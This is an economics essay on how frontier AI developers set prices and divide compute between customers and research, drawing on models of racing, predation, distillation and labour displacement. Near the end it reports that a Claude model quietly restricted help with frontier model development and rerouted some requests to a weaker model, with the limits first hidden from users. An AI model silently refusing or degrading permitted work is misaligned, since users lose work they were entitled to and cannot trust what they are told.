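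AI research is uncertain and experience matters, so either pattern is possible. But in many of these models, firms race hardest when they are close together. A developer with a rival just behind it probably has more reason to move chips away from serving customers than one that is years ahead, even if the developer with the longer lead is surer of winning.

The early economic models also fit AI poorly because they assume the winner gets everything, as it would with a perfect patent. An AI developer gets no patent for being first to a capable model. It has to keep its lead through secrecy, scale or speed, and selling the model can put that lead at risk.

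### When each sale makes the next one easier

In learning-curve models, a firm's costs fall as it sells more, so each sale makes it a stronger competitor later. In *The Learning Curve, Market Dominance, and Predatory Pricing*, Cabral and Riordan (1994) studied two firms that sell somewhat different products to one buyer after another. They asked whether the leading firm is more likely to win the next sale, and whether that likelihood increases with the size of its lead.

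A firm's lead tends to grow if the firms care either very little or a great deal about the future. In between, it may or may not. When the lead does tend to grow, society gains from learning but the firms end up worse off, because they compete so hard for early sales that they give away more than they get from learning. An AI market that tips towards one winner could therefore be very good for customers for a few years but bad for investors.

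Besanko, Doraszelski and Kryukov (2012), in *The economics of predation*, split the reasons for a low price into two parts. A firm that wins a sale moves down its own learning curve, which they call the advantage-building motive. It also stops its rival from moving down the rival's curve, which is the advantage-denying motive. The firm sets its price so that

marginal revenue + building + (chance the rival would otherwise make the sale × denying) = marginal cost

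The two extra terms add up to b. If a sale improves a developer's future position by 2, a sale by the rival harms it by 3, and two-thirds of lost customers would go to the rival, then b is 2 + (2/3 × 3) = 4, which is the believer's b in the table above.

In the main example, the same costs and demand can produce very different prices. Each firm's unit cost starts at 10 and falls by 25% every time its experience doubles, until it levels off at about 3.25. In one equilibrium, both firms open at a price of −34.78, which means they pay buyers to take the product. The firm that wins the first sale then charges roughly 0 to 1 to keep the other from getting started. The follower has a 22% chance of leaving in each period, and once it leaves, the winner raises its price to about 8.6. In another equilibrium, both firms open at 5.05, neither is pushed out, and the price settles at 5.24.

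If firms think they can drive out a rival, they have a reason to charge prices low enough to do it; otherwise, they share the market. Buyers do slightly worse over the whole period when firms try to drive each other out, because the later monopoly price costs them more than the early giveaways save them. Even when firms share the market, the opening price is only half of cost.

A belief in a single winner can thus push prices down a long way without any change in technology. But several features of the AI market weaken the effect:

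- Sales have to improve the developer's position. Serving a lot of people probably does teach a developer how to serve them more cheaply, and their data may help with training. Still, much of a new model's advantage comes from research. If models increasingly generate their own training data, customers will matter less.
- The model has two firms. Besanko and colleagues point out that with more firms, driving one out helps all the survivors, so each would rather leave the expense to somebody else. Google can also pay for its AI from other businesses, which makes it hard to drive out.
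- The firms never run out of capacity. Suppose Anthropic wins a customer from OpenAI while OpenAI has a queue. OpenAI serves the next customer in the queue and loses very little. Denying customers to a rival works best when the rival has idle chips.

The last point also affects the model with 8 units. Besanko and colleagues show that the denying motive disappears when firms choose how much to sell and let the price adjust, because one firm's quantity then has no direct effect on the other's. Developers that are short of chips are closer to that case than to a price war, so b is probably smallest when compute is scarcest, which is also when v matters most to customers.

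A price below cost wouldn't show that a developer is trying to drive rivals out of the market. Cabral and Riordan (1997) found in *The Learning Curve, Predation, Antitrust, and Welfare* that a firm can price below cost without engaging in predation, and that predation doesn't require a price below cost.

### What a short horizon does

A developer that sells at a discount is making an investment that takes time to pay off. Suppose it spends $1 on a discount to win a customer, who then brings in $0.50 of profit in each of years 2 to 5. Ignoring interest, the developer gets back $2.00, twice what it spent.

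Now suppose there is a 50% chance each year that something overturns the market, such as a rival's self-improving system, and makes the customer worthless. The chance that the market survives to year 2 is 25%, to year 3 is 12.5%, and so on. The expected return is

$0.50 × (0.25 + 0.125 + 0.0625 + 0.03125) ≈ $0.23

The developer loses 77 cents of its dollar. With these figures, the discount breaks even at a yearly risk of about 19%, so a developer may decide against this kind of investment even if it doesn't expect an upheaval next year.

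In the believer's case, if the whole benefit came from future profits like these, the same risk would cut b from 4 to about 0.5 and raise the price from 6 to about 7.8. Urgency can also raise v, so a developer that thinks the race will end soon has two reasons to charge more.

However, the calculation assumes that the developer has no influence over the upheaval. If customers help it win, some of what they provide is worth more when the horizon is short. Data for next month's training run or revenue that pays for chips this quarter still arrives in time to help, while loyalty that takes five years to become profitable does not. So a developer in a hurry might drop its introductory discounts and free plans but still compete for customers who pay immediately or whose work is useful for training. Its average price could rise or fall.

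A leader can also pull further ahead when firms have short horizons. In Cabral and Riordan's earlier result, firms that care very little about the future don't invest in winning customers, but the one with lower costs can still charge less, so it tends to win the next sale and lower its costs again.

### Sales that help rivals

So far b has included only benefits, but some sales harm the seller. The clearest case is distillation, in which a competitor sends the stronger model many questions and tasks and trains its own model on the answers. The competitor can also have the stronger model grade the weaker model's work or write tasks for it to practise on.

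Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese developers of distilling its model Claude through more than 16 million exchanges from about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of the exchanges, Moonshot AI for over 3.4 million and DeepSeek for over 150,000. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so the companies went through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

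The evidence for the distillation campaigns is fairly detailed. Anthropic traced some accounts to named researchers and matched MiniMax's activity to its public product plans. According to Just Security, OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had got around OpenAI's access limits to collect its models' outputs. In September 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI named six Chinese developers in a joint advisory and described distillation as the core of the developers' strategy. Chen and Li (2026) reported in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* that China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless and described distillation as a common, neutral technique.

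It is less clear how much distillation helps. The US agencies say it significantly shortens development and lowers the cost of training. But EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) points out that the disclosures don't measure its role in China's AI sector as a whole. The accusers also have something to gain, as Anthropic uses the campaigns to argue for limits on chip exports to China. Thompson believes distillation is a real problem, but notes that nearly everyone except the frontier developers benefits from pretending it isn't, because distillation gives them cheaper models.

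Even if distillation does a lot of harm, a developer probably shouldn't charge more in response. If each of the 16 million exchanges used 1,000 input tokens and 2,000 output tokens, they would cost about $1.4 million in total at Claude Fable 5.2's prices. Long coding sessions might raise that to $14 million. Doubling the price would drive away many ordinary customers but would hardly deter a company that would otherwise have to do the research itself.

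The harm from distillation also doesn't grow steadily with sales, because a rival can get the number of good answers it needs whether the developer has a thousand other customers or a million. In the economic model, distillation is therefore a fixed loss from selling at all, rather than a lower b. The believer with a v of 6 and a b of 4 is 16 better off selling 4 units than selling none. If the loss from copying is 10, it keeps selling at a price of 6. If the loss is 20, it stops selling. It doesn't raise its price in either case. A developer worried about distillation should therefore tend to check who its customers are, delay the release or keep the model to itself, and evidence of the worry is to be found in those decisions.

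Contracts are a cheaper defence against copying. OpenAI and Anthropic both have terms that forbid customers from using outputs to train competing models. If such a term worked perfectly, the developer could sell to everyone else at the ordinary price and lose nothing to copying. The term works best against an identifiable company that has assets and is within reach of a court. Against a reseller with thousands of fake accounts, the developer can do little more than close them, and Anthropic found that new accounts replaced the ones it banned. Anthropic therefore also looks for suspicious patterns of use, shares information with other developers, and is working on ways to make outputs less useful for training without making them worse for customers.

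### Building the next model with a rival's best one

A rival may be able to catch up by using a leader's model to do research, without copying the model's answers. Suppose a leader uses its sixth model to help build its seventh, and its seventh to help build its eighth, which it then sells. A follower could use the eighth model to do the research for a ninth, and so catch up with or even overtake the leader without paying for the research behind the seventh and eighth. If this works, recursive self-improvement doesn't give the leader a lasting advantage, because followers can use the best research tool available each time the leader releases a model.

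It's not clear how the leader would enforce a ban on rivals using its model for AI research. Anthropic recognises distillation by looking for tens of thousands of near-identical prompts, but someone who asks a model to fix training code or plan an experiment looks much like any other programmer. The leader could make its model refuse to help with AI research, but that would also turn away universities, start-ups and many ordinary software companies.

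A developer could instead keep its best model for its own researchers and sell a weaker general model, a very capable but narrow one, or products the best model has made. OpenAI has taken a smaller step in this direction by hiding its reasoning models' full chains of thought, which competitors could use as training data. This offers limited protection because competitors can ask a model to write out the reasoning behind a completed answer, as Anthropic found DeepSeek doing with Claude.

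A leader could also sell its best model but limit how much each customer can use it. This would work if AI research needs a huge amount of inference, because a follower would soon hit the limit while most customers never noticed it. If a follower needs only a few well-chosen suggestions from the model, a limit won't help much. The follower also needs its own chips to run the experiments and train the next model, so access to the current one doesn't help a company without chips. All of these defences fail if someone steals the model's parameters.

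The speed of self-improvement probably matters most. Suppose the leader sells each model six months after starting to use it internally. If each new generation takes six months to develop, followers are one generation behind. If AI researchers cut the development time to six weeks, the same delay puts followers about four generations behind. A developer that expects very fast self-improvement can therefore get a large lead from a short delay, without stopping sales. One that expects slow progress would have to hold its models back for years to get the same lead, and would lose years of revenue.

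The threat of being copied also lowers the value of research. Gilbert describes a case in which the first firm to develop a new process is safe without a patent, because a second firm would have to pay for the same research and competition would then wipe out its profit. Distillation and borrowed research tools weaken that protection by making the second firm's research cheaper. This reduces the leader's prize, and with it v. A developer that can't stop followers therefore has more reason to use its chips for customers, which lowers the price. If the prospect of copying halves v from 6 to 3, with b at 0, the price falls from 8 to 6.5.

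## The arguments from labour displacement and economic concentration

A developer can expect AI to transform the economy without expecting it to improve itself. Human researchers with ever larger data centres might produce models that do most office work, and two arguments about prices start from that possibility. One is that a model is worth far more than its tokens cost if it can replace a worker, so the developer has no reason to sell it cheaply. The other is that the eventual winner will own so much of the economy that today's revenue hardly matters.

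### A price based on the wage

Spellbook sells software that drafts and reviews contracts in Microsoft Word, partly using Anthropic's models. According to Anthropic's *Spellbook runs 530,000 contract reviews a month with Claude*, the software has cut lawyers' time on a contract from ten hours to one. Suppose, for illustration, that a lawyer costs $100 an hour and the model reads 2 million tokens and writes 100,000 for each contract. Sacra's company profile *Anthropic* lists Claude Opus 5.5 at $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens, so the tokens would cost $10 per contract.

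| One contract | Dollars |
|---|---|
| Lawyer's time without AI (10 hours) | 1,000 |
| Lawyer's time with AI (1 hour) | 100 |
| Most a customer would pay for the AI's work | 900 |
| Possible price of a finished review | 300 |
| Tokens at list price | 10 |

A company that buys $10 of tokens from a developer and sells the resulting review for $300 keeps $290 before its other costs. The developer therefore has an obvious reason to sell reviews itself.

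But the wage only sets the most a customer would pay. If several companies sell equally good reviews, and each spends $10 on tokens and $30 on everything else, competition pushes the price towards $40. A company can therefore price by the value of the work only if it has few close competitors, however capable its model is. Mass displacement would also lower the most a customer would pay. If so many lawyers lose work that the price of an hour of their time falls to $60, the nine hours saved are worth $540 instead of $900.

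A developer that charges $300 still wants to run its model efficiently, because it keeps whatever it saves on compute, even if customers don't get a low price. If it is short of chips, halving the compute needed for each review also lets it sell twice as many reviews.

In the 8-unit model, customers will pay more for AI that can replace workers. Suppose the developer can now sell x units at a price of 20 − x instead of 10 − x, and values each unit of research compute at 6. It then sells 7 units at 13 instead of 2 units at 8. The price is higher, but research gets only 1 unit of compute instead of 6. This happens only if customers will pay more today. If a developer expects that its models won't replace workers until 2030, that belief can affect today's price only by making research or early customers more valuable.

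### Selling work instead of tokens

In *Up the Stack*, Narayanan and Kapur discuss what it would take to charge for work. Their essay is part of the AI as Normal Technology project, which is based on the view that AI will follow many of the patterns of earlier technologies. They suggest that Claude Tag, which Anthropic launched in June 2026, may be the first product from a major developer designed to work like an employee rather than a tool. A company that sells such "digital workers" can compete for everything employers spend on labour, which is far more than they spend on software. OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, has said that revenue should "scale with the value of intelligence".

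Narayanan and Kapur don't expect developers to charge for results soon, because results are hard to measure. If a developer charges a business for each customer complaint resolved, the business can put several complaints into one ticket, and the developer can close tickets without fixing anything. To set a better price, the developer would need to know a lot about how each business works.

Anthropic's current prices have little to do with wages. Sacra reports that Anthropic charges $0.08 for each hour a managed agent is active, on top of the tokens. The hourly fee comes to $160 for a 2,000-hour working year. Usage-based charges brought in 79% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and subscriptions brought in the rest.

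Some of the money also comes from software budgets rather than payrolls. The Information's *New Data Show Anthropic, OpenAI and Other Upstarts Are Eating into Software* cites data from the procurement company Zip in which AI providers accounted for 8% of spending. There is also some evidence that AI is replacing labour. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* page lists a survey of 1,106 employed Americans in which one in five said that AI now did work they had once given to a colleague or contractor. That could mean fewer hours for someone else, but the survey doesn't measure how many jobs AI has replaced.

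### Why broad automation favours wide sale

If most of AI's value comes from doing ordinary work, a developer has to sell to many employers to collect it. In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025), Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argue for that premise. They calculate that public and private research together explain only about a fifth of the growth in US labour productivity since 1988. The US spends about 20 times as much on labour in general as on research labour, and much of the benefit of research goes to people other than the company that paid for it.

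They conclude that developers will make more money from agents that do routine office work than from models that help scientists. They also expect AI to automate many ordinary jobs before it can take over research completely, since researchers have to manage long projects, work with other people and often handle equipment.

The argument holds only if compute limits self-improvement, as the sceptics in the earlier dispute believe. Averages for the whole economy are also a poor guide to a developer's own AI research, which improves the product it sells. If a few more chips for that research could start an intelligence explosion, the developer might value them more than any customer would.

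*Will explosive growth stem primarily from AI R&D?*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that AI research may be automated early because AI researchers are so well paid. An AI worker that costs $60 an hour to run would be worth using in place of a researcher who costs $500 an hour, but not in place of an office worker who costs $40. At $1 an hour, it would be worth using in place of either, and there are far more office workers. The reply also points out that AI research is lightly regulated and tolerates many failed attempts, and that developers already have the data and expertise to automate it.

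So as AI labour becomes more plentiful and cheaper, developers have more reason to sell it widely instead of using it for research first. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that the data centres under construction could support more AI agents than the US has workers. If that's right, a shortage of AI labour may not last long, though developers could still give much of the new capacity to research.

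Developers might also neglect ordinary customers without charging them more. *Slow takeoff for AI R&D, fast takeoff for everything else* predicts that for a year or two, public models will do much worse than they could at tasks unrelated to AI research, because the most talented staff will be improving the models' ability to do AI research. Token prices might keep falling, but the cost of completing an ordinary task would fall more slowly than it could have.

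### Entering customers' markets

Developers have already begun to compete with companies that buy their models. Anthropic launched a legal plugin for Claude on 2 February 2026, and shares in legal publishers fell the same day. RELX, the parent of LexisNexis, had its steepest one-day fall since 1988, according to *Why Lawyers are Switching to Claude AI (2026 Guide)* (Pajkovic, 2026), published by Spellbook. *AI to ROI News & Analysis* (Rike and Buchanan, 2026) notes that in November Anthropic launched applications that compete with Google's and Microsoft's.

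Customers can respond by changing suppliers. Sacra cites a November 2026 Forbes report that Spellbook moved much of its model spending to OpenAI after Anthropic's Claude for Legal entered its market. But OpenAI had also entered the legal market. OpenAI's *Introducing Astra for Law* (2026) announced a version of its best model for law firms and legal software companies on 17 September. *Yesterday Came OpenAI's Launch Into Legal* (Ambrogi, 2026) reports that the launch included 26 plugins from legal software vendors. OpenAI presented its product partly as a base for companies like Spellbook to build on, which may have made it seem less of a threat.

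Price may have been another reason to switch. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, describes how OpenAI's deep discounts won business from Replit, Rippling and others that had gone to Anthropic. Spellbook could also switch easily because it had used OpenAI's GPT-5 since August 2025 (LawNext, *Spellbook Becomes One of the First Legal AI Platforms to Launch GPT-5*, 2025).

It's not clear that Anthropic's entry hurt Spellbook. Sacra's *AI Headlines Lifted Spellbook Demos* reports that, by Spellbook's count, its demonstrations to lawyers rose from about 200 a week in December to 450 a week after the news about Claude. Demonstrations aren't sales, but publicity for a large entrant can bring customers to a specialist. Lawyers also got a cheaper option. According to Pajkovic's November 2026 update, a Claude subscription costs a fraction of what an enterprise legal AI subscription does, though Claude lacks data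 on market terms and a live connection to a service for checking whether cases are still good law.

Semafor reported in July 2026 that some executives in other industries also feared that AI developers would learn their business while helping them install AI, and then compete with them. Anthropic's head of healthcare, Syed Mohiuddin, replied that "Claude Code didn't kill Replit and Cursor", two coding companies that had flourished alongside Anthropic's own coding agent. Semafor's writer thought the important question was whether a developer could earn more by helping a law firm draft contracts or by drafting them itself.

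Software companies often sell to their competitors without holding any view about the future of labour. Google sells Claude through its cloud service alongside its own Gemini models. IBM moved into services as computer hardware became a commodity. Narayanan and Kapur note that business software companies have kept gross margins of 75% or more for decades. Those margins alone give a company that sells tokens a reason to want a software business.

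Moving into applications can even lower prices. Korinek and Vipra (2024) note in *Concentrating Intelligence* that a company that owns both stages of production can remove one of two markups. Suppose a developer is the only supplier to the only application company, which can sell x units at 10 − x each, and that compute costs nothing. The developer charges the application company 5 per unit, and the application company charges its customers 7.5. If the developer sells the application itself, it charges customers 5, sells twice as much and earns 25 instead of 12.5. But it may then refuse to supply competing applications, or charge them more.

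### Whether present revenue matters to a future winner

The argument from concentration starts with how much the winner could earn. Sacra estimates that Anthropic's revenue was running at $80 billion a year at the end of October 2026, while Korinek and Vipra put the world economy at about $100 trillion. Suppose the winner could collect half of that, or $50 trillion a year. A developer with Anthropic's revenue could then give up a year of it to raise its chance of winning by 0.16 percentage points, and break even in expectation after one year of the winner's income.

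But revenue also pays for chips, so giving it up can lower the chance of winning. The argument therefore depends on investors being willing to replace the lost revenue. It also depends on the winner keeping its prize, which governments would have strong reasons to tax or take over.

Present profit looks more valuable under a different view of the same future. If machines do most of the work, income will go mainly to people and companies that own assets, and it will be hard to become an owner later by working. *Anton Leicht on how middle powers avoid losing everything* advises governments not to let foreign investors buy domestic factories and chip suppliers too cheaply. It warns that selling a robotics factory for a few billion dollars now could mean giving up a stake in the future economy for decades.

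The same reasoning applies to a developer's profits. A dollar invested today grows to $1.63 in ten years at a return of 5% a year, and to $13.79 at 30%. A developer that expects such high returns should be reluctant to give up profit now by turning away customers or selling at a discount.

Valuing revenue more highly can raise the price, although it lowered the price for the developer short of money in the 8-unit model. A developer that has no use for research, but gets an extra benefit of 4 from each unit sold, charges 3. If it then values each dollar of revenue at two dollars, it raises its price to 4, which is closer to the revenue-maximising price of 5.

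This works only if property rights survive the transition and the assets are still cheap. If investors already expect an AI boom, they will have bid up the price of land, power plants and chip factories. The developer also has to expect a higher return from those assets than from its own research. Otherwise it would spend the money on chips, and the argument would again depend on how much the chips improve its chances.

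### Whether the winner would make a profit

Both views assume that somebody will earn a great deal from advanced AI. Korinek and Vipra explain how one developer might come to dominate. Training a model costs a lot, but running it for another customer costs little, so a large developer can spread the training cost over more sales. Suppose customers pay a total of $100 billion a year above the cost of serving them. The market can support five developers if staying at the frontier costs each one $20 billion a year, but only two if it costs $50 billion, unless the market grows as well.

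Korinek and Vipra also think that self-improvement, which they call an "intelligence feedback loop", could let the leading developer keep extending its lead if progress doesn't get harder too quickly. They think other forces that favour the leader are weaker than they were for social networks and online marketplaces, because one person gains little when another joins ChatGPT and users' data isn't the main source of better models. But people do tend to stay with a service they already use.

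The market became more competitive while Korinek and Vipra were writing. Their September 2023 draft described OpenAI's GPT-4 as well ahead. A year later, 14 companies had models that beat the original GPT-4, and xAI had reached the top three within 17 months of its founding. Korinek and Vipra compare this with the early years of digital platforms, when many companies accepted losses because each hoped to be the survivor. If AI follows that precedent, penetration pricing would last until most rivals had left the market.

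Self-improvement could also remove the profits that make it attractive. Suppose several developers' AI researchers keep finding better methods until there is little left to find. If the developers also buy similar chips and train on similar data, customers won't be able to tell their models apart. If a job costs $2 to run and one developer charges $10, another can charge $9 and take its customers. They keep undercutting each other until the price is close to $2. AI might then do most of the world's work while its developers earn almost nothing and the owners of chips, land or private data do much better.

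This conflicts with Korinek and Vipra's feedback loop only if both happen at once. A leader could pull away for a year before its rivals caught up at the limit of what the methods allow. Even a few months as the only seller of AI that can do most jobs might repay the leader's investors, or give the leader enough political power to stop rivals from catching up. The zero-profit argument therefore holds only if competitors survive until the models converge. A developer that believes the argument has less to gain from the race and more reason to earn money while its model is still better than the others.

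Narayanan and Kapur reach a similar conclusion about prices without relying on self-improvement, which they consider a highly implausible way for one developer to take the market. They expect the price of inference to approach marginal cost because the best models are similar, developers have similar costs and customers can switch easily, as Spellbook did when it moved to OpenAI. Competition from slightly weaker models also makes it hard for the leaders to keep prices up.

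Open-weight models can have this effect even with few customers, as Patience (2026) argued in *Patience on AI*. A buyer who could run one cheaply can use that option to bargain for a lower price. In October 2026, Meta published an 816-billion-parameter model that runs on two desktop computers.

Thin margins would be a serious problem for an industry with such large investments. Narayanan and Kapur calculate that recovering $4 trillion to $8 trillion over five years at a 5% net margin would require $16 trillion to $32 trillion in annual revenue. The upper figure is about a quarter of the world economy.

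Their forecast is for a mature market, in which models improve more slowly and chips are no longer scarce. They acknowledge that the research firm SemiAnalysis disagrees and expects scarce compute to keep margins high. While chips are scarce, a developer can't take all of a rival's customers by undercutting it, so prices can stay above marginal cost.

Narayanan and Kapur expect developers to look for profits in products that are harder to leave. An agent that has spent two years learning how a company works, with access to its documents and a record of past decisions, is difficult to replace even if the model inside it is not. Tokens could then be very cheap while the products built on them were expensive. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert, whom they cite, goes further and predicts that frontier developers will let their sales of direct model access decline to protect these more profitable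 products. Customers who buy tokens would then get worse service because developers wanted to protect their profit margins, rather than because they believed in self-improvement.

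## What ordinary pricing predicts and what the expectation predicts

A developer may charge a lot for direct access to a frontier model to protect a more profitable product. Several other ordinary reasons can lead to the same price, often at the same time.

### Ordinary reasons for a high price

The model may simply be costly to run. To produce each token, the chips have to read the whole model and the conversation so far from high-bandwidth memory, which is scarce. The chips can use one reading of the model for many customers' requests, so the cost per token also depends on how busy they are. Rolfes (2026), in *Anthropic Is Winning on Value, Not Price*, a note for the financial data company PitchBook, puts the cost of serving a frontier model at roughly $6 to $8 per million output tokens.

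If a developer is short of chips, its price can rise far above that cost. According to a summary by the economist Brad DeLong, *Anthropic 3Q26 Profit Over $1B* (Brookhart, Huang and Patel, 2026) bases its profit forecast on chips and power staying scarce until at least 2027, which lets a developer with a frontier model charge what the work seems to be worth. A shortage can also lead a developer to exclude some customers. Stratechery noted that offering Anthropic's Mythos to subscribers, who don't pay for each use, would have made the company's shortage much worse.

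Versioning can produce a high top price even when serving costs nothing. Suppose a law firm would pay $50 for a job done by the best model and $12 for the same job done by a small one, while a student would pay $10 for either. If the developer sells only the best model, it earns $50 at a price of $50, or $20 at a price of $10. If it sells the small model at $10 and the best one at just under $48, it earns almost $58, because the law firm still prefers the best model. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) found that the actual prices of flagship, mid-range and economy models had followed sharply different paths since 2020.

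Some customers care more about quality than price because a failed attempt wastes their staff's time. Rolfes assumes that each failure costs $17, about ten minutes of an employee's time. Claude Opus 4.8 costs $0.60 per attempt, and at an assumed 90% success rate, a completed task costs an average of $2.56, including failures. Meta's Muse Spark costs about $0.13 per attempt, but at an assumed 75% success rate, a completed task costs an average of $5.83. At those success rates, Opus is cheaper whenever a failure costs more than $2.24.

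Some buyers do seem to reason this way. The Vercel AI Gateway gives software companies access to many models. According to TechRadar's *Anthropic becomes the 'Apple of AI' as it grabs most revenue*, Anthropic received 65% of the money spent through the gateway in July 2026 but handled only 30% of the tokens, so its customers paid more than four times as much per token as other developers' customers.

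It's less clear how customers respond when the price of a model changes. *State of AI* (2026), which analysed 100 trillion tokens on the routing service OpenRouter, found that a 10% lower price was associated with only 0.5% to 0.7% more use. This figure compares different models, and better models tend to be both more expensive and more popular, which hides the effect of price. If customers really responded so weakly to a price change, a developer could raise its price by 10% and collect about 9% more revenue, and it would have reason to keep raising it. In a survey for *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), about 35% of 69 paying ChatGPT users said that they would switch to a competitor or stop using AI if the price rose by 25%. If they all did so, OpenAI would lose at least 18% of its revenue from this group, though people don't always do what they say in surveys.

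Customers may also stay with an expensive developer because switching is inconvenient. Their chat history and personal settings, for example, don't transfer easily. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) cites OpenRouter data from mid-2025 in which closed models handled about 80% of tokens, at $1.86 per million against $0.23 for open ones. By July 2026, closed models from the four leading US developers had only 23% of the traffic, so the inconvenience of switching protects expensive developers only up to a point. But OpenRouter's customers can switch unusually easily. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) notes that OpenRouter's data excludes large companies with negotiated contracts, and that companies which have tested a model inside their own systems probably switch more slowly.

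Training costs affect prices indirectly. Once a model exists, the money spent training it is gone, like the cost of the widget factory described earlier, so it doesn't change the most profitable price. But high training costs keep out rivals, so the remaining developers can charge more.

Finally, a developer may limit access to a model because people could misuse it to cause serious harm. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 openly passed some requests about cybersecurity and biology to a weaker model. Customers may experience this as rationing, but such a limit should ease when safeguards improve, even if chips are still scarce.

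### What a price can reveal about a belief

A high price may also depend on a rival's costs. *Learning the Cost of Reliable Inference* (Rontogiannis, Artola Velasco and Gomez Rodriguez, 2026) gives an example in which two providers' answers are equally good, but a token costs one provider $0.01 to produce and the other $0.04. If they compete on price, the lower-cost provider can charge about $0.04, four times its cost. If its rival's cost fell to $0.02, the price would halve, even though the lower-cost provider's own costs and beliefs had not changed.

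Outsiders usually don't know a developer's costs either. Rolfes applies a cost of $7 per million output tokens to every model and concludes that Meta loses money on Muse Spark at $4.25. If the true cost were $3, Meta would have a margin of 29%. Rolfes estimates gross margins of 72% on Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and 86% on its Mythos 5. The LessWrong post *I'm guessing Opus 4.8 to be based on the same pretrain* estimates 83% to 89% for the two models, using costs calculated from the hardware and guesses about the models' size. Rolfes says a price cut may reflect better economics or a subsidy, which are "indistinguishable on a sheet".

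A price cut is therefore weak evidence against the expectation explanation when serving costs are falling. DeLong reports that SemiAnalysis thinks Anthropic's gross margin on inference rose from about 38% to over 70% within a year, even though the company cut some list prices. For example, if serving costs fall from $15 to $6 per million tokens and a developer cuts its price from $25 to $20, customers pay a fifth less but the margin rises from 40% to 70%. The developer might have cut its price to $12 without the expectation, but readers couldn't tell that from its price list.

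Sales can also pay for research compute or supply useful data, so a developer may cut prices because it expects self-improvement. Beliefs also differ within a company. The head of research may expect an intelligence explosion while the people who set prices are trying to meet a quarterly sales target.

### Observations that could separate the explanations

Some decisions are more informative than prices. The table's expectation column separates self-improvement from a single winner where their predictions differ.

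| Observation | Ordinary pricing predicts | The expectation predicts | How well it separates them |
|---|---|---|---|
| High price at the top tier | Likely, because of costs, scarce chips or versioning | Likely, if research chips are very valuable | Hardly at all |
| Losses taken to gain customers | Likely while investors or advertising pay for growth | Likely with a single winner, less likely with self-improvement alone | Poorly |
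| Use of newly delivered chips | They go to the customers or products that earn most | Research gets most of them while customers wait | Moderately |
| Price at which the developer rents compute | It pays up to what the chips would earn, and rents out spare ones | It pays more than that for research, and turns down good offers for its own chips | Well, if outsiders know how it uses the chips |
| Gap between internal and sold models | It lasts as long as testing and preparation for sale require | It widens as models get better at research | Moderately |
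| Refusal to sell to AI rivals | The developer tries to stop copying and competing products | It also tries to stop rivals from using its model for AI research | Poorly, because one rule can do both |
| Response to a rival's price cut | The developer matches it if it has spare chips | With self-improvement, it lets customers leave and uses their chips for research; with a single winner, it matches the cut | Moderately |
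| Response to evidence that AI research is speeding up | Little change in how it divides its compute | Compute moves from customers to research | Best of the eight |

A company's use of new chips can be a misleading sign of whether it expects self-improvement. Microsoft held chips back from cloud customers for its own products and researchers. Its finance chief, Amy Hood, said that its cloud business, Azure, would have grown by more than 40% if it had received all the GPUs that came online over two quarters. According to Stratechery, Microsoft's chief executive said that the company's own products had higher gross margins and a higher lifetime value, meaning that each customer was worth more in total. An outsider who saw only that researchers got chips while cloud customers waited might have suspected a belief in self-improvement.

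Rental prices are more informative because they show what more compute is worth to a developer. If a developer rents out a chip for $3 an hour when its own researchers could have used it, the research is probably worth no more than that to the developer. DeLong wrote in July 2026 that xAI, Meta and Google were renting Anthropic GPUs once reserved for training their own models. That is hard to reconcile with an urgent belief in self-improvement at those three companies, unless the chips were poorly suited to their current research. A high bid may also have another explanation. DeLong had heard that Anthropic was buying capacity to make its accounts look better before it listed on the stock market.

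A capability gap between the models developers use internally and the ones they sell is also ambiguous, because two motives could explain it. Whitfill expects developers that automate their research to keep their best models for internal use and release significantly less capable ones. Big Technology predicts the same gap if developers want to build better software products than their competitors. To tell these motives apart, an outsider would need to know whether researchers or product teams were using the unreleased model.

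Anthropic's treatment of AI developers raises a similar problem. The documentation for Claude Fable 5, quoted in Willison's *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (2026), describes limits on help with frontier model development, such as building systems for large training runs. It cites the models' ability to "accelerate their own development" and an existing ban on using Claude to build competing models. According to the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*, critics suspected that the company wanted to avoid helping its competitors. Anthropic initially hid the limits from users, then made them visible after complaints but kept them in place (The Next Web, 2026). Its stated reason suggests that it takes self-improvement seriously. However, it estimated that the limits would affect only about 0.03% of traffic, so they are weak evidence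 of how it treats other customers.

A developer's response to a rival's price cut can also be hard to interpret. In July 2026, Rolfes proposed that if Anthropic or OpenAI cut the price of its flagship by at least 15% before the end of August, the market was in a price war, and if neither did, it was dividing into tiers. Either outcome would be consistent with ordinary pricing. To test the expectation explanation, an outsider would have to find out how the developer used the chips that had served any customers who left.

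### A jump in research ability

The most informative test is a case where a developer's models become much better at AI research while its serving costs and customer demand stay the same. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a developer whose AI eventually does research ten times as fast as at the start, using the same compute. An extra research chip there also adds ten times as much progress. If the developer expects this progress to lead to an enormous prize, it has a strong reason to move chips from serving customers to research.

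An ordinary developer has much less reason to do so. Under Epoch AI's rule of thumb, described earlier, a developer might use 10 units of compute for training and 10 for inference. If better research methods make each unit of training compute four times as effective, the developer can provide the same service with 5 units of each. It can use the 10 units it saves to improve the model and serve more people, but an even split still uses the least compute. Each research chip achieves more, but the developer also has less inference compute left to save.

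In the 8-unit model, if a jump raised the value the believer places on research compute from 2 to 6, the believer would move two of its four customer units to research and raise its price from 6 to 8. An ordinary developer that still valued research compute at 2 would keep its allocation and price the same.

An ordinary developer with a close rival might also move some chips to research, because a slightly better product could win many customers. A small or brief shift would therefore be weak evidence that a developer holds the expectation. A large shift that lasted while paying customers were waiting would be much harder to explain without it.

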